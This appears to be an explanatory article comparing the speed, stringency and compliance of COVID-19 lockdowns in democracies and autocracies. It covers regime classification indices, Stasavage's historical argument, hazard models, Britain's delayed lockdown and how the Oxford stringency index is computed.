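# Speed, stringency and compliance of COVID-19 lockdowns in democracies and autocracies

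## Lockdowns, regime types and what theory predicted

In the first months of 2020, almost every government restricted its citizens' movement to slow the spread of COVID-19. These restrictions, collectively called lockdowns, included stay-at-home orders, school and workplace closures, and bans on gatherings. Because so many countries responded to the same threat within a few weeks, political scientists and economists had a large body of data for studying the old question of whether autocracies acted faster and more strictly than democracies, and whether their citizens complied more.

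### Speed, stringency and compliance

Speed is how long a government took to impose a restriction. Researchers count from a date common to all countries, such as 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, or from each country's first confirmed case. Stringency is how severe the announced restrictions were. Most researchers take it from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (the Oxford tracker, or OxCGRT), a daily record of government policies in more than 180 countries that combines the separate measures into an index from 0 to 100. Compliance is how far people followed the rules. Nobody could observe it directly across many countries, so many researchers infer it from mobility, the change in people's movement from before the pandemic, estimated from phone location data.

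An invented country, Arvonia, confirms its first case on 1 March 2020. On 4 March its government closes schools and workplaces and orders everyone to stay at home, and the stringency index jumps to 90. Over the next two weeks, phone data show movement falling by only 15 percent, because most workers live on what they earn each day and the police cannot patrol the outer districts. Arvonia's lockdown is fast and strict, but compliance is low. If the government had waited until April and only advised people to stay at home, and movement had then halved, Arvonia would have done badly on speed and stringency but much better on reducing movement, the measure that bears most directly on infection.

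Even Arvonia's speed depends on when the count starts. It acted 3 days after its first case but 34 days after the WHO's declaration. A neighbour that found its first case on 25 January and locked down on 1 March would be slower counting from the first case (36 days) but faster counting from the declaration (31 days).

### How researchers classify regimes

Regime type means whether, or how far, a country is a democracy or an autocracy. Several organisations score it, including Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) used those ratings to sort countries into four types. A democracy must score above 2, on a scale of 0 to 4, for both real multiparty competition and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy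 Index, which runs from 0 to 1. A liberal democracy must also protect individual rights and have courts and a legislature that check the executive. To qualify, it needs high scores for access to justice and transparent law enforcement, and more than 0.8 on an index of liberal principles. Other democracies are classed as electoral democracies. An electoral autocracy formally holds multiparty elections for the executive and the legislature but undermines them in practice, while a closed autocracy does not hold such elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025.

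The same ratings also yield continuous scores, such as V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. Researchers who use it preserve the differences between countries of the same regime type, but in the usual regression they assume that a step from 0.2 to 0.3 matters as much as one from 0.7 to 0.8.

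Freedom House (2026), an American organisation, awards 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and labels countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its analysts score the freedom that people enjoy in practice, so abuses by insurgents as well as by governments can lower a country's score. The Center for Systemic Peace's Polity project scores countries from −10 to +10. It classes those at +6 or above as democracies, those at −6 or below as autocracies and the rest as "anocracies". The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2020* averages five category scores, built from 60 indicators, for an overall score from 0 to 10. Full democracies score above 8, flawed democracies above 6 and hybrid regimes above 4; the rest are authoritarian. Its categories include political participation and political culture, which the other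 indices mostly leave out, and it draws on opinion surveys as well as experts.

These measures agree on the clear cases. As Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) points out, all of them separate Norway and Chile from North Korea and Saudi Arabia. When Lührmann and colleagues compared their classification of democracies and autocracies with six others, the results matched in roughly 88 to 93 percent of country-years. Classification is harder in the middle of the scale, where any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Macedonia scored 0.53 on the Electoral Democracy Index in 2016, just above the cut-off, but its margin of uncertainty reached down to 0.48. Nord and colleagues' best estimate for 2025 is 87 democracies, but they say the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Researchers who use Freedom House or Polity must also choose where to put the cut-off, since neither has an agreed one.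 A literature survey that Lührmann and colleagues cite found at least 14 ways of drawing the line with Freedom House's ratings and at least 18 with Polity's.

Some countries whose regime type is disputed matter a great deal to comparisons of lockdowns. India ordered 1.3 billion people to stay at home. According to Our World in Data, V-Dem's data class India as an electoral autocracy from 2017, while other sources still class it as a democracy, so one of the largest lockdowns counts as autocratic or democratic depending on the dataset. Singapore's classification also varies. Kleinfeld (2020), in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed it as an autocracy that had performed well, while the Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 6.03, barely inside the range for flawed democracies.

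The 2020 edition of the Economist Intelligence Unit's index has a worse problem, because its analysts marked countries down for the lockdowns themselves. They lowered the score for personal freedoms in 118 of 167 countries, including 65 of the 75 democracies but only 26 of the 57 authoritarian regimes, which had less freedom to lose. France's restrictions on movement reduced its score from 8.12 to 7.99, which moved it from full to flawed democracy. Using these scores to explain stringency would be circular, because strict lockdowns partly caused the lower scores. Scores from 2019 avoid this problem, but they still count public confidence in government as part of democracy, so a link between the index and compliance might really be a link between trust and compliance.

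Polity's public data stop at 2018, so anyone who uses them to study the pandemic must assume that regimes had not changed since. The Center for Systemic Peace later rated the United States at +5 at the end of 2020, below its own threshold for democracy, and back at +8 for 2021.

### The rival predictions

The case for an autocratic advantage starts with veto points, actors whose refusal can stop a decision, such as coalition partners, second chambers, constitutional courts and regional governments. A ruler who faces few of them can decide on a lockdown and order it the same day. Weak legal rights affect stringency more than speed, since a government that need not defend a curfew in court has less reason to choose a milder measure. Coercion affects compliance, because breaking the rules is riskier where police and surveillance reach into daily life.

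Democratic leaders also had a reason to hesitate. The Economist Intelligence Unit reported that governments had expected a public backlash against broad restrictions. Only limited protests followed, but fear of a backlash could still have delayed decisions.

Those who expected democracies to do better argued that voters may punish leaders for avoidable deaths, which gives leaders a motive to act early. The political scientist Axel Cronert later developed this idea into a theory of precaution. Free information should also help, because doctors and journalists can report an outbreak without permission, so the government learns of it sooner and cannot deny it for long. People who can check what their government tells them, and can remove it from office, also have more reason to trust it when it asks for a sacrifice, so they may stay at home without police enforcement.

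Several of these arguments can be true together. Autocracies might impose lockdowns faster because they have few veto points, but get less compliance because trust is low. The effect of elections is harder to predict, since voters who punish governments for deaths can also punish them for closed shops and lost wages, and it is unclear from theory alone which they will mind more.

The link between democracy and trust is weaker than it seems. Kleinfeld, writing at the end of March 2020, agreed that social control depends more on voluntary compliance than on enforcement, but argued that trust no longer follows regime type. In the surveys Kleinfeld cited, China's government was the most trusted by its own people and Singapore's ranked sixth, while Italy's was trusted about as little as Hong Kong's, which nearly 60 percent of the population distrusted. The Chinese figure may be too high, because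 people in a country that punishes criticism may not tell a pollster what they think, but this doubt does not apply to the Italian figure. Kleinfeld's evidence of poor Italian compliance is less persuasive. Movement in Lombardy had continued at about 40 percent of its normal level even as police charged tens of thousands of people, but that is still a fall of about 60 percent, and some of the remaining trips must have been lawful.

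Kleinfeld's other proposed explanation was state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out and enforce its decisions. Capacity is only loosely tied to wealth or regime type. Vietnam, an authoritarian, lower-middle-income country, used much the same testing and tracing strategy as richer, democratic South Korea, and in early March it was running far more tests than the United States. A comparison of regimes that ignores capacity may credit autocracy or democracy for the work of a competent civil service.

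### Stasavage's historical argument

In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, David Stasavage (2020) argued that each form of government has a strength that comes with a particular weakness, and he rejected the search for an overall winner. An autocracy with high state capacity concentrates power and can act at once, but the same control lets it hide or ignore a threat. In a democracy, information leaks out and the public can demand a response, but the response may be slow because power is dispersed.

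China showed both sides of the autocratic pattern in early 2020. Its government first suppressed news of the outbreak in Wuhan, then imposed a quarantine that no court or protest could delay. Vietnam closed its border with China early. Russia acted quickly at first, but Vladimir Putin then chose to play down the problem and leave it to regional governors. Autocracies with little state capacity may suppress information without being able to impose effective measures. Stasavage's example is Burundi, whose government expelled WHO officials.

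Stasavage traced the pattern back a thousand years, mainly through famines, because no state could do much about an epidemic before the modern understanding of disease. In 1012 drought ruined the rice crop in China's Yangtze valley. Emperor Zhenzong obtained thirty thousand bushels of a drought-resistant, fast-ripening rice already grown in Fujian and sent it to the stricken areas, along with officials to teach farmers how to grow it. The famine eased greatly. Yet in 862, when drought and locusts brought famine to Huainan and Henan, Emperor Yizong kept requisitioning food from those provinces for armies in the south. In England, after the rains and crop failures of 1315, Edward II could not hide the famine from a parliament of barons and local representatives, but he could not relieve it either. He tried to restrict prices and grain exports, but he had only a few dozen officials, and the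 merchants seem to have done largely as they pleased.

The comparison between Zhenzong and Edward doesn't isolate the effect of a parliament, because Zhenzong ruled without one but also had a bureaucracy. Edward may have failed because he lacked officials rather than because he had an assembly. Stasavage connects the two, since European kings shared power largely because they lacked the staff to rule alone, but that connection does not hold for a modern democracy with a large civil service. The two Chinese famines are stronger evidence, because the response changed from neglect to rescue while the form of government stayed broadly the same.

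If that is right, autocracies should differ from one another more than democracies do, but averages could conceal this. Suppose every democracy locks down after 20 days, while half of all autocracies lock down after 5 days and the other half, having denied the outbreak, after 35. Both groups average 20 days, so a researcher who compared only averages would find no effect of regime type, even though it had shaped every response.

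Stasavage then asked how a democracy might act more decisively, and considered three ways.

- It can grant emergency powers. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for a single task and a limited time, and by the most detailed recent history this worked for three centuries. Modern versions have a worse record. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution allowed rule by decree, presidents came to use it routinely, and it helped Hitler to take dictatorial power by constitutional means. In 2020 Viktor Orbán in Hungary obtained the power to rule extensively by decree.
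- It can leave the emergency to local governments. This is the safest course for democracy itself, but often an ineffective one. In the Dutch Republic towns and provinces could refuse to pay for common defence, and the central assembly approved money for a naval force only in January 1654, months after the defeat at English hands that the force could have prevented.
- It can build central capacity for prevention and keep emergency powers narrow. Taiwan set up a National Health Command Center after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and in 2020 could combine health insurance, customs and phone data to find people who might have been exposed. South Korea passed laws on tracing and testing after its MERS outbreak of 2015.

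Stasavage preferred prevention but cautioned that voters may not reward it. Research on American elections found that voters reward incumbents for spending on disaster relief, but found no sign that they reward spending on preparedness. In 1976 President Gerald Ford tried to vaccinate the whole American population against a new influenza strain. The strain turned out to be mild, and Ford was ridiculed. This evidence counts against the prediction that elections push leaders to act early, and suggests that electoral pressure may come only once deaths are visible.

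Taiwan and South Korea both contained the virus early without the general lockdowns used in Western Europe. A low score on the stringency index can therefore mean either that a government neglected the threat or that it had dealt with it by other means.

### Two statistical tools

To test the predictions about compliance, researchers often use a regression with country fixed effects and an interaction term. Fixed effects give every country its own constant, which absorbs whatever stays the same there over the study period, such as geography or habits of travel. The researcher then compares each country with itself, on days of low and high stringency. An interaction term lets the effect of stringency differ between groups. In its simplest form the equation is

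mobility = *a* + *b* × stringency + *c* × (stringency × democracy) + error,

where *a* differs from country to country and "democracy" equals 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy. Here are invented figures for one country of each kind, with mobility as a percentage change from before the pandemic:

| | Mobility at stringency 20 | Mobility at stringency 70 | Change per point of stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
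| Autocracy | −20 | −40 | −0.4 |
| Democracy | −5 | −35 | −0.6 |

In the autocracy, a 50-point increase in stringency is associated with a further 20-percentage-point fall in mobility, so *b* is −0.4. In the democracy, the further fall is 30 percentage points, or −0.6 per point of stringency, so the interaction term *c*, which is the difference between the two, is −0.2. The effect per point of stringency is therefore 50% larger in the democracy, even though people in the autocracy moved less at both levels. Someone who compared only the final column of mobility figures, −40 in the autocracy and −35 in the democracy, would have wrongly concluded that stringency had a larger effect in the autocracy.

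Fixed effects cannot remove every confounder. If democracies are richer and more of their people can work from home, the same order will reduce movement more there, whatever people think of the government. To separate the role of income from that of regime type, a researcher has to let the effect of stringency vary with both. Fear is another confounder, because governments tend to tighten the rules when the news is worst, and some people would have stayed at home then anyway.

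Studies of speed usually use event history analysis, which models how long it takes until something happens. The hazard is the chance that a country which has not yet acted will act today. Suppose 100 democracies and 100 autocracies start with open schools, and each day 10 percent of the democracies and 20 percent of the autocracies whose schools are still open close them. The hazard ratio of autocracies to democracies is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, which means that on any given day an autocracy that has not yet acted is twice as likely to act as a democracy that has not. It does not mean that twice as many autocracies have acted by a given date, or that they acted in half the time. On the first day 10 democracies and 20 autocracies close their schools, and on the second day 9 of the remaining 90 democracies and 16 of the remaining 80 autocracies do. After five days the totals are about 41 democracies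 and 67 autocracies.

Event history analysis can include governments that never impose a given measure, which a comparison of average delays leaves out because they have no delay to average. It treats them as not having acted by the time the data ended. It can also account for conditions that change daily, such as the number of cases. The most common version, the Cox model, assumes that the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups adopt a measure, stays constant over time. If autocracies were quicker in the first week and slower in the third, a single hazard ratio near 1 could hide both differences.

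Hazard ratios have a margin of error. An estimate of 1.3 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.1 is compatible both with no difference between democracies and autocracies and with autocracies being twice as likely to act on any given day.

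## January to March 2020: from Wuhan to a worldwide wave of lockdowns

On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. On 23 January 2020 the authorities shut down the city's public transport and stopped residents from leaving. Within days they extended similar restrictions to most of the surrounding province of Hubei. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. For the next three weeks European governments mostly limited themselves to measures against travellers from China.

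Late on 20 February, doctors in Lombardy, in northern Italy, diagnosed a man who had not been to China. By 23 February the Italian government had sealed off 11 towns and threatened to imprison residents who tried to leave. On 8 March it closed off all of Lombardy and 14 provinces outside it, and on the evening of 9 March it extended the restrictions to the whole country. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

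Other governments then imposed lockdowns at almost the same time. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, date Ireland's lockdown to 12 March, those of Albania and Poland to 13 March, Spain's to 14 March, Serbia's to 15 March, and those of Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania to 16 March. England had voluntary distancing from 17 March and a mandatory lockdown from 24 March, each announced by the prime minister the day before. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March, and India's national lockdown took effect on 25 March. These dates mix measures of different severity. Ireland closed its schools and colleges on 12 March but did not order people to stay at home until 27 March, so its lockdown began either 3 or 18 days after Italy's, depending on which measure counts as the lockdown.

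### The early claim of an autocratic advantage

On 23 February Xi Jinping told officials that the results of China's response so far had shown the advantages of Communist Party leadership and of the country's socialist system. The next day the WHO-China Joint Mission (2020), a team of 25 Chinese and foreign experts, finished a nine-day tour of China. Its report called the country's response "perhaps the most ambitious, agile and aggressive disease containment effort in history".

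The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN built an opinion column, *Ambitious, agile and aggressive* (2020), around that sentence. The column also quoted the team's leader, Bruce Aylward, as saying that he would want to be treated in China if he had the disease. In the state-run *China Daily*, Wang (2020) reported the team's advice that other countries should learn from China's experience and prepare at once to take similar measures.

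The praise was for the measures and for what Wang called the public's "collective commitment". Italy, a democracy, restricted the movement of 60 million people on 9 March, and many other democracies had followed by the end of the month. The praise therefore does not support an argument for autocracy, because that argument assumes a democracy could not have done the same.

China's timing was also worse than it looked. As Stasavage pointed out, its government first suppressed news of the outbreak. On 3 January police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness, and officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The lockdown began 23 days after the first public report of the cluster. Italy sealed off eleven towns within three days of finding a locally infected patient, although it had the great advantage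 of knowing what the disease was.

China's lockdown looks faster when measured by confirmed cases. China had confirmed fewer than 600 when it closed Wuhan, while Italy had confirmed more than 9,000 by the time of its national lockdown. In *Effect of Implementation of the Lockdown on the Number of COVID-19 Deaths*, Palladino, Bollon and colleagues (2020) attribute China's success to containment in Hubei at a very early phase of the epidemic. But the Chinese count was too low. British scientific advisers came to realise that the virus was causing substantially more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, according to Baroness Hallett in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement as chair of Britain's public inquiry.

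China was only one autocracy, and others responded differently. Iran announced its first cases on 19 February, held a parliamentary election two days later and refused to quarantine Qom, where its outbreak had begun. Belarus never ordered a national lockdown. Generalizing from either country would have led to the conclusion that autocracies are slow. Some observers were already arguing, contrary to Xi, that democracies handle epidemics better. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* describes a February 2020 analysis in *The Economist* of epidemics since 1960, which found lower death rates in democracies and suggested that authoritarian regimes may be ill suited to problems that require a free flow of information. Unlike arguments based on China alone, that analysis compared many countries, but it measured deaths in earlier epidemics rather than the speed of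 lockdowns.

### Neighbours and democracy in the OECD

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) examined how quickly countries adopted policies against the virus in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. Four of the five policies they studied had spread to about 80 percent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, within two weeks in March, even though those countries had very different hospitals, populations and numbers of infections. The researchers suspected that governments were copying one another.

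The study covered all 36 members from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It used the Oxford tracker to find the day on which each government applied each of five policies nationwide: school closures, workplace closures, the cancellation of public events, restrictions on internal movement, and public information campaigns, which restrict nobody. It left out public transport closures because only nine countries had imposed them nationwide. It counted time from each country's first confirmed case.

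The researchers used a Cox model adapted for repeated events, since one country could adopt several policies. The model covered 138 adoptions. Its explanatory variables included the number of countries in the same region, such as Northern Europe or the Americas, that had already adopted the policy, and V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index for 2019, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers controlled for COVID-19 deaths, income, tax revenue, inequality, hospital beds, the share of old people, urbanisation and population density.

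Each earlier adopter in the region was associated with a 32 percent higher hazard of adoption (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Three more such adopters would therefore multiply the hazard by about 2.3 (1.32³). A country's own deaths were a poor predictor of adoption.

Each additional point on the 100-point democracy scale was associated with a hazard of adoption about 6 percent lower (hazard ratio 0.939, interval 0.881 to 0.999). Sebhatu and colleagues described this as slightly slower adoption, which understates the difference, because the ratio is for a single point. Over ten points, a little more than one standard deviation in their sample, it compounds to 0.53, so on a given day the more democratic country was about half as likely to act. The interval for ten points is wide, from 0.28 to 0.99, which is consistent with anything from a very long delay to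 almost none.

The delay was mainly in closing schools and workplaces. Stronger democracies also adopted fewer and milder measures. The results held, and became somewhat clearer, when extreme democracy scores, such as those of Turkey and Hungary, were moved closer to the rest.

Stronger democracies also followed their neighbours more closely, which the researchers had not expected. The coefficients from a version of the model with an interaction term imply that one more adopter in the region multiplied the hazard of adoption by about 1.2 in a country that scored 70 for democracy and by about 1.5 in one that scored 90. The difference in speed therefore shrank as more countries in a region acted. A country ten points more democratic than another had less than a third of the other's hazard before any neighbour had acted, and a little over half once five had.

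Copying could plausibly explain these results, but it is hard to prove. Countries in the same region shared borders and travellers, so an outbreak next door signalled a real risk that a country's own death count did not yet reflect. Alarm was also rising everywhere in mid-March. Because the model measured time from each country's first case rather than by calendar date, the number of earlier adopters may have been a proxy for that general alarm. Sebhatu and colleagues found that the pandemic declaration of 11 March did not account for the pattern, but a variable that changes on a single date cannot capture fear that grew daily. Adoption within the region predicted speed more strongly than adoption across the OECD, which is somewhat better evidence for copying.

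The finding on democracy is narrower than its wording suggests, because the OECD contains almost no autocracies. The average democracy score was 83, with a standard deviation of only 9. Turkey and Hungary were the only members that V-Dem did not class as democracies, so the study in effect compares stronger with weaker democracies. Extending the estimate to a closed autocracy with a score of 10 gives the absurd result that it would be about a hundred times as likely to act on any given day as the average OECD member. Other early studies with wider samples also found that democracies were slower, but that claim has to be judged on the evidence in those studies.

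### Britain's delay

Britain locked down two weeks after Italy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, describes the response of the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late". Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month".

At first the British government tried to slow the virus rather than suppress it. On 9 March, the day of Italy's national lockdown, Steven Riley of Imperial College London completed a paper for the government's modelling advisers. In it he urged the government to switch to intense controls such as a lockdown. The public learned of the paper only in June, from Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). By 13 March, the Inquiry found, it was clear that there were several times as many cases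 as officials had thought and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others. It made staying at home compulsory on 23 March.

The Inquiry concluded that the mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 (48 percent) fewer deaths by 1 July. Hallett also argued that the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. If so, Britain's restrictions were so stringent in late March partly because the government had acted slowly, and a researcher who took the high stringency score as a sign of a vigorous government would have misjudged it.

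The estimate of deaths comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). They built a model in which people pass from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with separate routes through care homes and hospitals, and fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in each of England's seven health service regions. They then used it to simulate the first wave with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range with a 95 percent probability under the model) of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week earlier could therefore have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. With the lockdown a week later, estimated deaths rose to 132,800.

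A week matters so much because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method that requires no assumptions about how long people stay infectious. They estimated that confirmed cases in England grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day before any measures took effect, 1.06 under voluntary distancing and 0.96 under lockdown. At 1.21 a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week. When they simulated introducing both sets of measures a week earlier, total cases by 1 June fell by 74 percent and deaths by about 34,000, and new cases dropped to the same level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.

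In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented its figure. He wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the executive summary overstated the number's certainty by wrongly saying that modelling had "established" it. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the mandatory lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the wording was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence.

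The correction about the voluntary measures is the more important of the two. The 23,000 deaths are an estimate of the toll from the whole response running a week late, so the late stay-at-home order must account for only some of them. Going roughly by Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, if only the lockdown had come a week earlier, daily cases by late April would have been about half as high, since (0.96/1.06)⁷ is about 0.5. If the voluntary measures had also come a week earlier, daily cases would have been about four fifths lower.

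Other critics doubt the models. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, whose analysis GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, accused the Inquiry of passing off speculative modelling as historical fact. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) question whether full stay-at-home orders were necessary to reverse the waves of infection. Knock and colleagues' model is weak on this point because it lets the trend in transmission change only on the dates of major policy changes. If frightened people had begun to stay at home on some other day, the model could attribute the effect to the nearest policy.

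Wood and colleagues also argue that the government neglected the harm to health from economic damage, and they estimate that each year of life saved cost more than ten times what the health service normally accepts for a drug. Their argument is weaker against an early lockdown than a long one if acting a week sooner would have halved the time people spent at home. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

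The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account of March 2020 gives little support to the theory that democracies were slow to act because too many actors could block decisions. Boris Johnson's government faced few such veto points but still acted late. It largely bypassed its own Cabinet and relied on existing public health law, which the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said allowed rapid action at the expense of parliamentary scrutiny. The Inquiry blamed the delay on scarce tests, misleading assurances from the health department that the country was well prepared, and a lack of urgency at the top of government.

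The second wave gives the veto-point argument more support. In Scotland, a small group of ministers made the decisions and quickly imposed strict local measures, and the country avoided a national lockdown that autumn. The Welsh Cabinet, which decided mostly by consensus, received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, the rival parties in a power-sharing executive were advised to impose six weeks of restrictions but chose four, and later let the restrictions lapse for a week before reimposing them. England is again the exception, because power there was centralised, yet the government passed up a short lockdown in September or early October and had to order a longer one on 5 November.

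## How restrictions and movement were measured

Comparing lockdowns across 180 countries requires common scales. Most researchers have relied on the Oxford tracker to measure the restrictions and on Google's phone data to measure how the public responded.

### Compiling the Oxford tracker

The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government recruited the first coders in March 2020, largely from its own postgraduate students. In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (2021), Hale, Angrist and colleagues describe a team that had grown to about 400 volunteers, who together knew 88 languages. Most followed four to six countries or regions each. They searched government announcements, reports by international organisations and news articles, rated each policy's severity and saved a copy of the source. New coders took a short test, and the team settled difficult cases in weekly meetings.

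Hale and colleagues write that a second coder reviews every entry, and they present the low rate of revision as a sign of accuracy. About 87 percent of the 1.2 million data points entered between June and December 2020 were unchanged at the end of the year, but most of these had not been reviewed. The team had reviewed or changed only about 320,000 data points, and it had confirmed just over half of these without edits, or about 14 percent of the total. It had edited the rest, but the real error rate is probably well below one half, since some edits followed from changes to the coding scheme and reviewers may have looked at doubtful entries first.

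Coders date a policy from the day it took effect, according to the interpretation guide of OxCGRT (2022). A closure announced on Friday that starts on Monday is therefore recorded from Monday. In studies of speed, this introduces an error of a few days at most. It is a bigger problem in studies of compliance, because people who stay at home as soon as they hear the announcement will seem to have reacted before any rule was in force.

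### The stringency index

Nine of the tracker's roughly 20 policy areas make up the stringency index. Coders rate each of the nine from 0 (no measure) to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4. The levels below follow OxCGRT's *Codebook version 3.7* (2022).

| Indicator | Levels above 0 | Maximum | Regional flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 1 advice to close, or major changes; 2 some levels must close; 3 all must close | 3 | Yes |
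| Workplaces | 1 advice to close, or major changes; 2 some sectors must close; 3 all but essential ones must close | 3 | Yes |
| Public events | 1 advice to cancel; 2 ban | 2 | Yes |
| Gatherings | 1 limit above 1,000 people; 2 limit of 101 to 1,000; 3 limit of 11 to 100; 4 limit of 10 or fewer | 4 | Yes |
| Public transport | 1 advice to close, or much less service; 2 closed, or off limits to most people | 2 | Yes |
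| Staying at home | 1 advice; 2 order with exceptions for exercise, shopping and essential trips; 3 order with minimal exceptions | 3 | Yes |
| Internal movement | 1 advice against travel between regions; 2 restrictions | 2 | Yes |
| International travel | 1 screening; 2 quarantine; 3 ban on arrivals from some regions; 4 ban on all | 4 | No |
| Public information | 1 officials urge caution; 2 coordinated campaign | 2 | Yes |

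The index has had nine indicators since the Blavatnik School of Government revised it in April 2020. The original had seven, so scores in the earliest studies are not strictly comparable with those in later studies.

Rules often differed within a country. Coders then record the strictest one, even if it covers a small part of the population, and use the regional flag to show its reach. The flag is 1 for a measure that applies to the whole country and 0 for one that applies to part of it. International travel has no flag, so coders enter the level that applies everywhere in the country. Each indicator then receives a score from 0 to 100:

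score = 100 × (*v* − 0.5 × (*F* − *f*)) / *N*

Here *v* is the recorded level and *N* is the maximum for that indicator. *F* is 1 if the indicator has a regional flag and 0 if it has none, and *f* is the value of the flag. The formula subtracts half a level from any measure that applies to only part of the country. An indicator at level 0 scores 0, and the index is the mean of the nine scores.

Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, calculate the index for one sample day. A nationwide order closing some levels of school scores 100 × 2/3, or 66.7. A ban on public events in part of the country scores 100 × (2 − 0.5)/2, or 75. The nine indicator scores add up to 395.8, which gives an average of 43.98, the index for that day. Elsewhere, the paper mistakenly states that the 0.5 is subtracted for nationwide policies. This must be an error because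 the formula, the sample day and the codebook all give regional policies the lower score.

The sample day also has no data for workplaces, and a missing indicator counts as 0. If the country had closed all but its essential workplaces, its true score would have been 55.1. The team publishes no index when more than one of the nine indicators is missing, so the error cannot exceed about 11 points. But the error always lowers the score, and it is most likely where public information is scarce, as it may be in a closed autocracy or a poor country with few news sites.

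### One strict region can set a country's score

The half-level deduction is small. The next table compares the scores of three hypothetical countries. The first runs a national information campaign and locks down a single region where 5 percent of its people live, the second imposes the same lockdown everywhere, and the third imposes milder rules everywhere.

| Indicator | Lockdown in one region | Same lockdown nationwide | Milder rules nationwide |
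|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 83.3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Workplaces | 83.3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Public events | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Gatherings | 87.5 | 100 | 75 |
| Public transport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying at home | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Internal movement | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| International travel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public information | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Index** | **61.6** | **74.1** | **49.1** |

The first country scores well above the third, although 95 percent of its people face no restrictions. If people inside the locked-down region are scored at 74.1 and everyone else at 11.1 (for the campaign alone), the population-weighted average is about 14. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* explains that the published figure shows the response of the strictest sub-region, which is correct except for the half-level deduction.

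This affects both democracies and autocracies. In January 2020, China's score reflected the closure of Hubei, a province with about 4 percent of the country's population. In February, Italy's score reflected the closure of 11 towns. A single strict state could likewise raise the score of the United States or Brazil. Small, centralised countries don't get this increase, so the index makes large countries look stricter and faster than they were. A researcher who measures speed by the date the index passed 50 would count the first country in the table as having locked down.

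Researchers can get around this problem by counting only nationwide measures, as Sebhatu and colleagues did, which the regional flag makes easy. Hale and colleagues suggest replacing a large country's national figure with a weighted average of its regions' figures. The tracker had separate regional data for the United States, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom by 2021, and for China, India and Australia by 2022.

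### Unlike measures with equal weight

Each indicator contributes up to 11.1 points. A coordinated information campaign adds all 11.1, although it restricts nobody. A nationwide stay-at-home order with the usual exceptions adds only 7.4, because the top level is reserved for stricter confinement, such as letting people leave home only once a week. A single rule can also count under two indicators. Under OxCGRT's coding guide, a limit of 10 people on gatherings also counts as a ban on public events unless the government explicitly exempts them, so this limit alone can add 22.2 points.

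The same level can cover very different rules. In spring 2020 Britain and France both scored 2 for their stay-at-home rules, yet people in France had to fill in a form before going out. Coders also record a curfew as level 2, even if people may go wherever they like during the day. Movement will fall less under a night curfew than under a full stay-at-home order, so people in a country that relied on curfews will seem less compliant. If autocracies used curfews more often than democracies did, this difference in policy could be mistaken for a difference in compliance.

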